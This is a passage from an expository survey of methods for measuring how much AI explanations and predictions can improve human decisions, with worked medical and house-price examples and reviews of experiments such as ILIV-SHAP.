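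More recently, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested in *Justified or Just Convincing?* whether the reasons a language model writes help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the reasons. For each group, they measured how often raters judged answers correctly when shown the reasons, then averaged the four rates. This keeps a rater from scoring well just by agreeing with a model that is usually right.

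Training that made models more accurate did little to improve this measure. In one 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school arithmetic rose by as much as 56 points during its later training. But one stage of that training, which teaches the model to write answers that people prefer, made its mistakes harder to spot. Among wrong answers that had fooled raters at first, the share that raters caught after reading the reasons fell from 72 to 60 percent. Rewriting the reasons in a different style didn't help, and neither did adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence. Revising the reasons after a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem did help for mathematics, and adding the results of an outside fact-check helped for factual questions.

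Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasons need outside information to help readers catch errors, which broadly supports Fok and Weld. A fact-check adds new evidence, so it can raise the ceiling. Comparing several attempts at a mathematics problem can help only a limited reader, because the answer already follows from the question and an ideal agent would learn nothing from the comparison. Some of the successes that Fok and Weld list are question-answering tasks in which the explanation could also supply evidence that people didn't have.

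The raters in most of these tests were language models. In a check with 19 undergraduates, the models agreed only moderately with the students, who were slightly less accurate with the reasons (81 percent) than without them (84 percent). The measure can also overstate how much an explanation helps. A rater who ignored the reasons and made a fresh judgement, right 80 percent of the time in every group, would score 0.8, well above the 0.5 that represents guessing.

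### Dividing the value between the explanation and the case

Since adding an explanation to the features never raises the benchmark, Guo and colleagues compare explanations by what each could do without the features. They divide the theoretic value into two parts:

independent value = R(Z) − R(∅)

contextual value = R(X) − R(Z)

The independent value is the gain available to an ideal agent who sees only the explanation. The contextual value is the remaining gain, which she would have to get from the features. In the two-feature example, suppose an explanation reveals only the symptom. The chance of disease is 0.6 when the symptom is present and 0.25 when it is absent, so the agent is right (0.6 + 0.75) / 2 = 67.5 percent of the time.

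| What the explanation reveals | R(Z) | Independent value | Contextual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom (x1) only | 0.675 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Test result (x2) only | 0.725 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Whether both are present | 0.775 | 0.20 | 0 |

The independent values of the symptom and the test add up to 0.25, more than the 0.20 available from seeing both, so an evaluator can't add the values of separate explanations to get their combined value. Knowing only whether both are present is as good as knowing everything, because "disease" is the best answer only when both are.

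This ranking depends on the score. Under the biopsy score with ε = 0.35, a biopsy is the better choice whenever the test is positive, with or without the symptom. Revealing the test result is worth 0.075, the whole theoretic value, while revealing whether the patient has both a positive test and the symptom is worth only 0.0625. But the test result is at least as useful as the symptom under every score. This follows from Blackwell's theorem, because flipping the test result at random in one case out of nine gives a signal exactly as informative about the disease as the symptom.

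Guo and colleagues also calculated these values from MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records and chest X-rays. The state was whether a patient had heart dysfunction, which they inferred from blood tests. They kept the biopsy score from their example, with ε = 0.5, so the results illustrate the method and should not guide treatment. After grouping similar X-rays, they found a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the prior-only score.

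They then compared four explanations of a model that predicted heart dysfunction from the X-ray. Two were feature scores, from LIME and SHAP, and two were examples of similar patients, one with the same prediction and one with a different one. The examples had higher independent values than the feature scores, but all four values were far below 0.12. Even with the best explanation, an ideal agent would still have to look at the X-ray to get most of the benefit.

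Guo and colleagues warn that the ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice. One reason is that people see the case as well as the explanation. The doctor who misreads tests already recognizes the symptom every time, so pointing it out does not improve her decisions, even though its independent value is 0.10.

The figure of a quarter also depends on where the scoring scale starts. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing the theoretic value with the prior-only score to judge whether a task has enough room for improvement. In the two-feature example, that ratio is 0.20 / 0.575, or 35 percent. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead of 0, and a right one still scored 1, the best decisions would be the same, but the ratio would be 0.40 / 0.15, or 267 percent. It is safer to compare the theoretic value with the smallest improvement that would matter in practice. Another option is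 to divide it by the gain from knowing the state for certain, which gives 0.20 / 0.425, or 47 percent, on either scale.

### Whether one ceiling for every explanation is useful

The name "theoretic value of explanation" is confusing, because the value is the same for every explanation of a given task, whether a careful heatmap or a random one. Guo and colleagues call this "a feature, not a bug", since an evaluator should check that the task leaves room for improvement before looking at any explanation. Hullman advises researchers to change the task if it leaves none.

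This is a good reason to calculate the ceiling, which would have revealed the problem with the lung-lesion task early. A hospital may not be able to choose another task, but it also benefits from knowing that no explanation of the available information can help much.

A high ceiling is much less informative, because it shows only that the case features are useful. The explanation may not help anyone use them. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which uses a similar benchmark, lists as a limitation that its values describe what an ideal decision-maker could gain. The model's prediction alone may also provide most of the benefit. In the two-feature example, a model that predicted disease only when both features were present would be right 77.5 percent of the time. Anyone who always followed it would reach the ceiling, so no explanation could improve their decisions,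 but the theoretic value would still be 0.20. To find out how much an explanation could still add, the evaluator has to look at the decisions people make with the prediction but without the explanation.

### Simulating the user

A different approach does measure each explanation separately. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a machine-learning model to stand in for the participant. This simulated user gets what a person in the study would see, such as the case, the prediction and a set of feature scores, along with the correct answers to some practice questions. The researchers then measure its accuracy on new questions and repeat the process for each kind of explanation.

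They compared simulated users with people on three tasks. In one, the user had to say whether a model's output would go up if a particular feature increased. In another, the user had to detect whether a model's training data contained a specific fault, in which the average age had replaced some people's real ages. For these two tasks, they recruited 20 people online for each kind of explanation. In the table, GAM stands for generalized additive model, which is simple enough for people to read off the effect of each feature.

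| Explanation | Effect of a feature: simulated user | Effect of a feature: people | Data fault: simulated user | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was the best explanation for one task and much worse than SHAP for the other, so it makes little sense to ask which is better in general. The large gaps between simulated users also appeared among people, but the small ones did not always. For example, the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation on the first task, but people did no better with it.

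The results are consistent with the proof. On the first task, LIME raised the simulated user's accuracy from about 60 to nearly 100 percent, even though the user already had the case and the prediction. The questions were about many different models, and the user didn't know which one it was facing, so LIME supplied information about the model, as an explanation would for the loan applicant. On the third task, the user had to guess a single model's prediction. An ideal agent who knew the model would need no explanation, but the simulated user was another kind of imperfect agent, and LIME helped because the user had to learn the model's behaviour from examples.

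This makes the method useful for choosing which explanations to test on people, and Chen and colleagues recommend it only for that. Simulated users don't get tired or misread a chart, and they can pick up patterns in a list of numbers that no person would notice. People were at least 10 points less accurate than simulated users in every comparison, and often 30 points less. A poor result is harder to interpret than a good one, because the explanation may be uninformative or the simulated user may not have learned to use it. Nothing can beat the rational benchmark on average, so a simulated user's accuracy on enough new cases is a minimum estimate of what an ideal agent could achieve with the same information.

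## Estimating the ceiling from real data

The two-feature example had only four kinds of patient, so a hospital could estimate the chance of disease for each by counting labelled cases. No two chest X-rays are identical, so each scan would be its own group of one, and counting would give a perfect score on any task.

The ideal agent knows how often the disease occurs with each signal. If each signal is a scan that appears only once in the data, that rate is either 0 or 100 percent, so the agent has in effect memorized the diagnoses. She would score 100 percent even if the diagnoses were random. This is overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in one dataset that won't recur in the next.

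Repeated signals reduce the problem only gradually. Suppose half of all patients have a disease and the signals are unrelated to who has it, so the true benchmark is 50 percent. If each signal appears twice, the two patients who share it will have the same diagnosis half the time, and the agent gets both right. The rest of the time she gets one right, so her calculated accuracy is 75 percent.

| Cases per distinct signal | Calculated accuracy (true value 50%) |
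|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 54% |

### Grouping similar cases

Guo and colleagues deal with this by treating similar cases as if they were the same signal. Their procedure searches for a good way to group them:

1. Split the labelled cases at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Choose which numbers of groups to try. Guo and colleagues suggest 10 to 200 for explanations and 50 to 500 for features, though in their own analyses they tried 10 to 100.
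3. Use a clustering algorithm to group similar explanations. Then take the cases that share both an explanation group and a model prediction, and divide them into smaller groups with similar features.
4. In each of these final groups, use the training cases to estimate the chance of each state, and find the best action.
5. Score these actions on the training cases and on the test cases.
6. Discard the grouping if the training score is higher than the test score by 0.01 or more. Repeat for the other numbers of groups, and keep the grouping with the best score.

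Suppose one group has 40 training scans, 12 of them from patients with the disease. The estimated chance of disease is 30 percent, and at ε = 0.1 the best action is to biopsy everyone in the group. A group with only three training scans, all from patients with the disease, would have an estimated chance of 100 percent, and its biopsies would get a perfect score on the training cases. If some test patients in that group are healthy, their biopsies score 0, and the test score falls below the training score. With many such groups, the difference between the two scores would be more than 0.01. With too few groups, the scores would match, but each group would mix very different patients and the estimated ceiling would be too low.

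In the paper's main text, the evaluator's last step is to keep the grouping with the best test score, but in the appendix's algorithm she keeps the one with the best score on all the cases, including those used to estimate the probabilities. The appendix version favours groupings that overfit slightly. Even the best test score is a little too high, because an evaluator who picks the best of dozens of groupings is partly selecting for luck. She can avoid this by setting aside a third set of cases and using it only once, to score the final choice.

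With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 75 percent, the test score has a standard error of 0.014. That is larger than the tolerance of 0.01, although the tolerance is small compared with the theoretic value of 0.12 that Guo and colleagues found for the hospital X-rays. An overfitted grouping can therefore pass by chance, so it is worth repeating the procedure with several random splits.

### Keeping explanations below the features

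The order in step 3 matters. An explanation computed from the features and the prediction can't give an ideal agent more information than they do, but grouping them separately could make it seem to. If the evaluator sorted the scans into 50 groups and the heatmaps into another 50, the heatmap groups might separate sick patients from healthy ones better than the scan groups do. The estimated contextual value, R(X) − R(Z), would then be negative, although the true value can't be.

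Guo and colleagues prevent this by ensuring that patients in the same final group always share an explanation group and a prediction. Knowing those two then adds nothing to knowing a patient's final group. A study that compares several explanations has to group them jointly in the same way, so that the final groups contain the information in all of them.

This uses up groups quickly. With two possible predictions and 10 explanation groups, there are 20 combinations, so 100 final groups allow the features to divide each combination into five. With 50 explanation groups, there are 100 combinations, so each gets only one final group and the scans add nothing beyond the explanation and the prediction. A small contextual value would then result from the grouping and would not be evidence that the explanation had captured what was in the scan. The guarantee also holds only for the cases used to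 estimate the probabilities. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, so the features can still score below the explanation on new cases.

### Training a model to supply the probabilities

The evaluator can instead train a predictive model to estimate the chance of disease from the signal, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) do in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*. She then finds the best action for each predicted probability and averages the resulting scores. This avoids sharp boundaries between groups, and a good image model can pick up details that clustering would lose.

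A flexible model can also memorize its training cases, so she needs cross-validation. She divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been predicted by a model that was not trained on it. Apart from chance variation, the ceiling is at least as high as the resulting score, because the ideal agent could always copy the model. If several types of model give different scores, the highest is therefore the most informative, though she should confirm it on new cases.

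She also needs to check calibration. Of the patients given a 30 percent chance of disease, about 30 percent should have it. Guo, Wu and colleagues prove that when the score runs from 0 to 1, calibration errors lower the estimated value by at most twice their average size. But the proof covers only losses she could undo by replacing one action with another every time the model recommends it. Good calibration doesn't show that the model has captured the information in the scan. A model that gives every patient the base rate is perfectly calibrated, yet using it would put the value of every signal at zero.

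The choice of model can make a large difference. Guo, Wu and colleagues tried three types on the same chest X-ray task, using the quadratic score:

| Model | Quadratic score | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.834 | 77.5% | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 0.841 | 77.1% | 0.026 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 78.9% | 0.036 | 0.076 |

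The highest estimated value is over 40 percent above the lowest. Guo, Wu and colleagues favour gradient boosting because it has the lowest calibration error, and they take the results as support for their theorem. However, the estimated values are inconsistent with the quadratic scores. Each estimated value should be the model's quadratic score minus the prior-only score, which is the same for every model. The neural network has the highest quadratic score, so it should also have the highest estimated value, but it has the lowest. The two columns probably come from different cases. An evaluator who calculated both on the same held-out cases would not have to choose between them.

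A trained model may also do better with an explanation than with the features used to produce it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains that processing a signal can create usable information for someone with limited computing power, as when a codebreaker decrypts a message she already had. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that machine learning models often learn more easily from a processed version of a text than from the raw words. So if a model predicts disease better from the heatmap than from the scan, Blackwell's theorem still holds, and the model has failed to extract all the useful information in the scan. The higher score is then a minimum estimate for the scan too. It also gives some reason to hope that the heatmap will help people, since their ability to process a scan is limited as well.

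### When participants see more than the ideal agent

Once patients are grouped, the ceiling is the best an agent could do knowing only a patient's group. But a participant in the trial sees the actual scan and may notice something that differs between patients in the same group.

In the two-feature example, suppose the evaluator groups patients by test result and ignores the symptom. The calculated ceiling is then 72.5 percent, which is too low because a doctor who sees both features can reach 77.5 percent.

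Guo and colleagues conclude that a trial should show participants the grouped signals. They mention a composite image, made by overlaying all the scans in a group, but warn that this isn't enough if the prediction and the explanation still come from the original scan. The prediction and explanation could carry information that the composite lacks, and the ceiling would again be too low.

This keeps the mathematics intact, but in most trials we would learn little about how people do their real work. Radiologists, for example, don't diagnose patients from composites. Guo and colleagues don't follow the advice themselves when they reanalyse two earlier text experiments, whose participants had read the original reviews. In most trials it is better to show the real cases and describe the calculated ceiling as a minimum. A minimum can still show that a task has room for improvement, but not that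 it has none, because participants who come close to it may still be well below what is possible.

### Information that is missing from the dataset

People may also know things that nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looks. The ceiling for the recorded features could then be too low even if the evaluator estimated it perfectly.

Guo and colleagues test for this by adding people's decisions to the recorded features, on the assumption that whatever people know will show up in what they decide. If the benchmark rises, so that

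R(recorded features, A^H) > R(recorded features),

then the higher figure becomes the new ceiling. Suppose 300 patients have identical records and 90 of them are ill. An agent with only the records should call them all healthy, and she will be right 70 percent of the time. But physicians judged 100 of these patients to be ill, and 60 of them were. Of the other 200, 30 were ill. An agent who also sees the physicians' judgements can follow them and be right about 60 + 170 = 230 patients, or 77 percent.

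A rise can have other causes. Adding the decisions splits each group into smaller ones, which makes overfitting more likely, so the comparison has to use held-out cases. With images, the decisions may reflect details of the scan that the grouping blurred or the model missed. The ceiling should go up then too, but the hospital needs a better model of the scans rather than new data about its patients. The new ceiling may still be too low, because a yes-or-no decision conveys less of what a physician knows than a probability would.

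*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that doesn't require a model of the outcome. It pairs patients whose recorded features are nearly identical. Suppose physicians admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home. If the physicians knew nothing beyond the record, which patient they admitted was a matter of chance, and swapping the two decisions should do no harm on average. If they knew more, swapping should tend to make the decisions worse. The test swaps the decisions in each pair with probability one half, scores the result, and repeats this many times. If the real decisions beat 990 of 1,000 shuffled versions, physicians who knew nothing beyond the record would do that well only about 1 percent of the time.

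Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, using the nine inputs of a standard risk score as the recorded features. They found strong evidence that physicians were using other information to decide whom to admit. The physicians' decisions could therefore improve on the score's, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. The test is less reliable when the patients in a pair differ slightly in their recorded features, because physicians may be responding to that difference. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the patients in the extra pairs are less alike.

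The two tests can disagree, because information can improve a prediction without changing the best action (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026, *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*). Among the 300 patients above, the chance of illness is 30 percent without the physicians' judgement and either 60 or 15 percent with it. Under the biopsy score with ε = 0.1, a biopsy is the best action at all three probabilities, so the judgement adds nothing to the benchmark. The swapping test could still detect the information in the judgement. An evaluator who wants the ceiling for a particular score should use the benchmark, but an unchanged benchmark doesn't show that people have no private information.

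Shah and colleagues compared a chest X-ray model with five radiologists on five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When a missed disease and a false alarm counted equally, the radiologist's reading had some estimated value for decisions in all 25. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed disease, the same readings had no estimated value in 18. The study took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer, so it measures agreement with colleagues and may miss cases where they were all wrong.

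Shah and colleagues also show that poor calibration can make information seem useful for decisions when it isn't. In a simulated task, a person's information was highly predictive but could never change the best action, so its true value for decisions was zero. They then distorted the estimated probabilities by enough to turn 50 percent into 73 or 27 percent. The estimated value became positive in 23 to 40 percent of cases when they distorted the probabilities that took the person's information into account, but stayed at zero when they distorted the model's own probabilities instead.

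### When people disagree about the score

So far the evaluator has needed a single score. If clinicians can't agree on how bad a missed disease is compared with a needless biopsy, she can repeat the calculation for a whole range of scores. Guo and colleagues do this with V-shaped scoring rules. Each has a threshold μ, the belief at which the best action changes, like ε in the biopsy score. For someone who believes that the chance of disease is p and acts on it, the expected score is

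1/2 + |p − μ| / (2m), where m is the larger of μ and 1 − μ.

Plotted against p, this makes a V with its lowest point at μ, where the decision-maker is torn between the two actions. The value of a signal at threshold μ is then

(average of |p − μ| over the signal's values − |base rate − μ|) / (2m).

In the two-feature example at μ = 0.5, the four chances of disease (0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1) lie 0.275 from the threshold on average, and the base rate of 0.425 lies 0.075 from it. The value is 0.275 − 0.075 = 0.20, the same as under plain accuracy. The other entries follow in the same way:

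| What the agent sees | μ = 0.25 | μ = 0.35 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.050 | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.071 |
| Test result only | 0.033 | 0.115 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Whether both are present | 0 | 0.096 | 0.200 | 0.071 |

When there are two states, these rules cover every possible score. Guo and colleagues cite a theorem by Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu, which relies on the fact that the payoff from any such decision is a weighted mix of V-shaped payoffs. If one signal is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for every decision about that disease, whatever the costs. Seeing both features is at least as good as the other two rows at every threshold. The test result and "whether both are present" can't be ranked, because the test result is better at low thresholds and worse at high ones. A hospital choosing between explanations that each revealed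 one of these facts would first have to settle which side of the crossover its costs fall on.

With real data, the evaluator checks a grid of thresholds. Guo, Wu and colleagues compared five chest X-ray models at thresholds 0.01 apart, and one model did best at every threshold. Such a lead is more convincing when it is larger than the margin of error, because all the comparisons use the same small sample.

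She may also want a single cautious number, and Guo and colleagues propose the lowest value across all thresholds from 0 to 1. As defined, this minimum is always zero, because at μ = 0 a needless biopsy carries no penalty, so the agent can biopsy everyone and no information can improve the agent's decisions. In the two-feature example, the value is zero at any threshold up to 0.1 or from 0.9 upwards. The minimum is useful only over a range of thresholds that people would seriously defend. If clinicians agree that the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.5, the lowest value of the two features is 0.05.

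A signal with a better worst case isn't necessarily better in general, though Guo and colleagues suggest at one point that comparing worst cases can replace the full comparison. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the test result has a worst case of 0.033, compared with zero for "whether both are present", but the test result is the poorer signal at 0.5.

### Signs of a bad estimate

One inexpensive check catches many mistakes. The evaluator shuffles the outcomes among the patients at random and runs the whole calculation again, including the search for the best grouping or model. The signals now say nothing about the outcomes, so the estimated value should be close to zero. If it is 0.05, an estimate of 0.12 from the real data is much less impressive. Other problems show up in the results themselves:

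| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A near-perfect ceiling on a task that experts find hard | Memorized cases, or a feature that gives away the answer | Score held-out cases, and remove anything recorded after the decision |
| The ceiling changes a lot with a new random split | Too few cases per group | Use fewer groups or collect more cases, and report the spread |
| No grouping passes the tolerance | Too little data for the numbers of groups tried | Try fewer groups or a predictive model, and leave the tolerance alone |
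| Predicted chances don't match actual frequencies | Poor calibration | Adjust the probabilities on separate cases |
| Model types give very different ceilings | Some models miss information or overfit | Compare them on the same held-out cases and take the best as a minimum |
| The explanation scores higher than the features | Separate groupings, or a model that can't fully use the features | Nest the groups, or train the model on both together |
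| Participants score above the ceiling over many cases | Coarse groups, a weak model or private information | Improve the model, then add people's decisions to the features |

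## Finding what people do not already know

People may already be using the case features well, even if the ceiling is high. To find out, an evaluator has them decide the labelled cases before they see an explanation. She then treats their decisions as another signal, like a test result, and calculates how well an ideal agent could do with that signal alone.

As in the test for private information, Guo and colleagues assume that people's decisions reflect what they know. If doctors pay attention to a blood test, their diagnoses will vary with its result, and an agent who saw only the diagnoses would learn something about who is ill. The assumption comes from economic models of signalling, in which observers work out what someone knows from what she does.

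### The part of the ceiling that decisions miss

The human-complementary value is the gap between the ceiling and the benchmark for people's decisions, A^H:

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(A^H)

In the two-feature example, R(X) is 0.775. Suppose the doctors diagnose the disease exactly when the test is positive. They are right 72.5 percent of the time, and an agent who saw only their diagnoses could do no better, so R(A^H) = 0.725. The human-complementary value is therefore 0.775 − 0.725 = 0.05, a quarter of the theoretic value of 0.20.

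An explanation Z can supply some of this itself and leave the rest for people to find in the features:

independent part = R(A^H, Z) − R(A^H)

contextual part = R(X) − R(A^H, Z)

| What the explanation reveals | Independent value without the doctors' decisions | Independent part of the 0.05 | Contextual part of the 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom (x1) only | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Test result (x2) only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
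| Whether both are present | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

On its own, the test result is worth more than the symptom. For these doctors, the symptom is worth more, because they already use the test and the symptom supplies everything they miss. It helps them only with patients who have a positive test and no symptom. The doctors diagnose the disease in all of these patients, but only 40 percent are ill.

The result depends on which doctors the evaluator asks. Suppose half rely on the symptom and half on the test. The test result is worth 0.10 to those who rely on the symptom, the symptom is worth 0.05 to those who rely on the test, and neither is worth anything to doctors who already rely on it. If the evaluator pools all the diagnoses without recording who made them, the test result appears to be worth 0.05 and the symptom 0.025. She might then highlight the test result for everyone, which would not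 help the half who already rely on it.

The measured value also depends on whether the doctors could see the model's prediction when they decided. If the model predicts disease only when both features are present, doctors who follow it already reach the ceiling, so the human-complementary value is zero. An evaluator who collected only the decisions doctors made without the model would find a value of 0.05, even though the doctors could gain all of that from the prediction alone.

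In an example from Guo and colleagues that uses real house prices, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material lowered the ideal agent's average percentage error by 24.2 points, compared with knowing only how prices are distributed. When the agent already had people's own price estimates, adding the same features lowered the error by 9 points (95% interval 8.1 to 9.9). The features could still add a lot to people's estimates, but an evaluator who looked only at the 24.2 points would have greatly overestimated how much.

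### What a decision can hide

People may know something that their answers don't reveal. Suppose a doctor makes perfect use of both features and diagnoses the disease only when both are present. Her answer of "no disease" covers patients with a 10, 30 or 40 percent chance of being ill. Under plain accuracy this doesn't matter, because the best answer is the same for all of them. But if the evaluator scores the same diagnoses by the biopsy score with ε = 0.2, the best action differs among those patients, and the human-complementary value is 0.025 even though the doctor has missed nothing. Asking the doctor for probabilities instead of diagnoses avoids this problem.

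The opposite problem arises when people draw the wrong conclusions from what they know. The benchmark R(A^H) is the score of an ideal agent who reinterprets people's decisions, and it can be much higher than their own score. Suppose doctors who look only at a test report a 95 percent chance of disease when it is positive and 5 percent when it is negative, while the true chances are 65 and 20 percent. Under the quadratic rule, the doctors average 0.750. The agent would replace their reports with the true chances and average 0.806, or 0.843 if given both the test result and the symptom. Overconfidence lowers the doctors' average score by 0.056, more than the 0.036 they lose by ignoring the symptom.

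Only the loss of 0.036 counts towards the human-complementary value, so an explanation that happened to make the doctors less confident could raise their score by more than this value. People may therefore still need help when the value is low, such as feedback on how often they are right.

Information can also be useful only in combination with other information. In an example from *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, two signals are like separate coin flips, and the state depends only on whether they match. An explanation that reveals one flip has an independent value of zero, because one flip alone doesn't help anyone guess the state. But it is very valuable to someone whose decisions reflect the other flip, because the two together determine the state. To credit each signal fairly, the paper uses the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, which averages what a signal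 adds to every possible combination of the others.

### When people know more than the record

Guo and colleagues first defined the human-complementary value in 2025 with a slightly different formula:

R(X, A^H) − R(A^H)

Here the ideal agent receives the features in addition to people's decisions, whereas in the later formula, R(X) − R(A^H), she receives them instead of the decisions. If people know nothing about a case beyond its recorded features, their decisions add no information to X and the two formulas give the same result, as they do for the doctors who act on the test.

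The two formulas give different results when people have private information. For the 300 patients with identical records, an agent is right 70 percent of the time with the records alone and 77 percent of the time with the physicians' judgements, whether or not she also has the records. The 2025 formula gives 0.77 − 0.77 = 0, which is correct because the records add nothing to what the physicians decided. The later formula gives 0.70 − 0.77 = −0.07.

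A negative value at least shows the evaluator that something is wrong. The result is more misleading when people have noticed some unrecorded information and overlooked some recorded information. Suppose an agent would be right 77.5 percent of the time with the features alone or the decisions alone, and 85 percent of the time with both. The features could then add 7.5 points to what people know, but the later formula gives zero.

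The formulas differ by exactly R(X, A^H) − R(X), the rise that indicates private information, so they agree once the evaluator raises the ceiling by that amount. An evaluator who uses the 2025 formula from the start doesn't need this correction.

### What any signal adds to any decision

A companion measure applies the same idea more widely. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, the later title of their paper on the value of information, which appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The agent-complementary information value of a signal V, given some decisions D, is

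R(D, V) − R(D)

When D is people's decisions and V is the case features, this is the 2025 formula. But D can also be an AI's predictions or the joint decisions of a human-AI team, and V can be anything that might add to D. If D is people's decisions and V is an AI's prediction, the measure gives the most that people could gain from the prediction. Swapping D and V gives what people could add to the AI.

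Guo, Wu and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts real gains, using an existing dataset in which 1,088 people gave their confidence in an answer before and after seeing an AI's. The middle columns of the table are in units of mean squared error.

| Task | Most the AI's advice could add | What people gained | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
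| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

They conclude that the measure predicts the improvement. The two tasks with the most to gain showed the largest gains, but people gained more than twice as much on Cities as on Census, even though they had less to gain on Cities. With only four tasks, this is weak evidence that the measure can rank tasks with similar scores on it.

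### From whole datasets to single cases

An average over a dataset can't show which cases the information helps with. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore define an instance-level version, which measures the gain only on cases where the signal takes a particular value.

In the earlier example of doctors who act on the test, an agent who knows that the symptom is present has no reason to overrule their diagnoses, so the information is worth nothing. If the symptom is absent, she should overrule every positive diagnosis, which raises accuracy on these patients from 65 to 75 percent, a gain of 0.10. Half of the patients lack the symptom, so the average gain is again 0.05.

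The instance-level measure can also put a value on misinformation. If the agent hears that the symptom is absent when it is present, she will answer "no disease" for everyone. She will be right 40 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if she followed the doctors, so the false information is worth −0.40.

Guo, Wu and colleagues use this property of the measure to build an explanation called ILIV-SHAP, after "instance-level information value". Ordinary SHAP computes the model's average prediction when only some of the features are known. It then scores each feature by how far adding it moves that prediction, averaged over the orders in which the features could be added. ILIV-SHAP averages in the same way, but scores each feature by how much adding it improves the decision of an ideal agent who acts on the partial prediction together with people's decisions.

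In one example, a patient has a positive test and no symptom, and a model gives the correct chance of disease, which is 40 percent. The agent accepts every prediction as correct.

| Features the model knows | Prediction | Best answer | Chance that it is right for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42.5% | No disease | 60% |
| Symptom only | 25% | No disease | 60% |
| Test only | 65% | Disease | 40% |
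| Both | 40% | No disease | 60% |

SHAP gives the symptom −0.21 and the test +0.19, so the two look about equally important. ILIV-SHAP gives the symptom +0.10. Adding the symptom first does not change the chance of a right answer, adding it after the test raises that chance from 40 to 60 percent, and the score is the average of these two effects. The same calculation gives the test −0.10. ILIV-SHAP would therefore point these doctors to the symptom, which is the feature they overlook.

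However, ILIV-SHAP would give the same scores for doctors who relied on the symptom and ignored the test. The benchmark for people's decisions is the same in every row, so subtracting one row from another cancels it. People's decisions affect the scores only if the agent would combine them with the prediction, and here the agent has no use for them once she has the prediction. So ILIV-SHAP marks the features that make a prediction useful for the decision, which aren't always the ones people have missed.

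*ComplLLM* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, applies the idea to text. It fine-tunes a language model to find signals that complement existing decisions, using the value of the information they add as the reward.

### The house-price experiment

Guo, Wu and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP in a preregistered online experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features of each house, then revised the estimates in a second round after seeing an AI's predictions. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as their squared error grew.

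Four of the features were easy to understand: the year built, the living area, the number of fireplaces and the number of cars that fit in the garage. The other two were the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish. The researchers renamed these "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled the numbers so that participants would have little idea what they meant.

One AI model used all six features, and the other used only the four clear ones. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's inputs so that it would be no more accurate than the other, and the average errors were 14.3 and 14.5 percent. Even so, an ideal agent who already had people's estimates could, in theory, lower its error by 4.6 percentage points using the six-feature model's predictions, compared with 2.0 points using the four-feature model's.

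Participants saw the prediction with no explanation, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and highlights. The highlights marked features whose ILIV-SHAP score passed a threshold equivalent to about 25 cents of bonus. The researchers calculated the ILIV-SHAP scores using estimates they had collected earlier from other people. The table shows by how many percentage points participants' percentage error fell between the two rounds, with 95 percent intervals.

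| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature model | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) |
| Four-feature model | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

SHAP alone made almost no difference with either model. With the six-feature model, the highlights improved on SHAP by 1.06 points (p = 0.002) and on no explanation by 0.98 (p = 0.010). They didn't significantly lengthen the task. This is encouraging because the highlights only marked which lines of the table to take seriously, and gave participants no new facts about the house.

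With the four-feature model, participants who saw highlights improved by 0.91 points less than those who saw SHAP alone. This difference, which the paper does not test, is almost as large as the gain from highlights with the other model, so the highlights had almost no effect on average across the two models. Perhaps they drew attention to features that participants had already taken into account. A hospital that wanted to use such highlights would first have to show that its model contains information its clinicians lack.

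The experiment also tested whether the model with more complementary information led to better decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues say that it did, but the overall difference was small (6.24 compared with 5.96 points) and not significant (p = 0.555). Without highlights, participants improved slightly more with the four-feature model. The measure correctly identified which model had more complementary information, but people gained more from that model only when highlights directed them to the information it contained.

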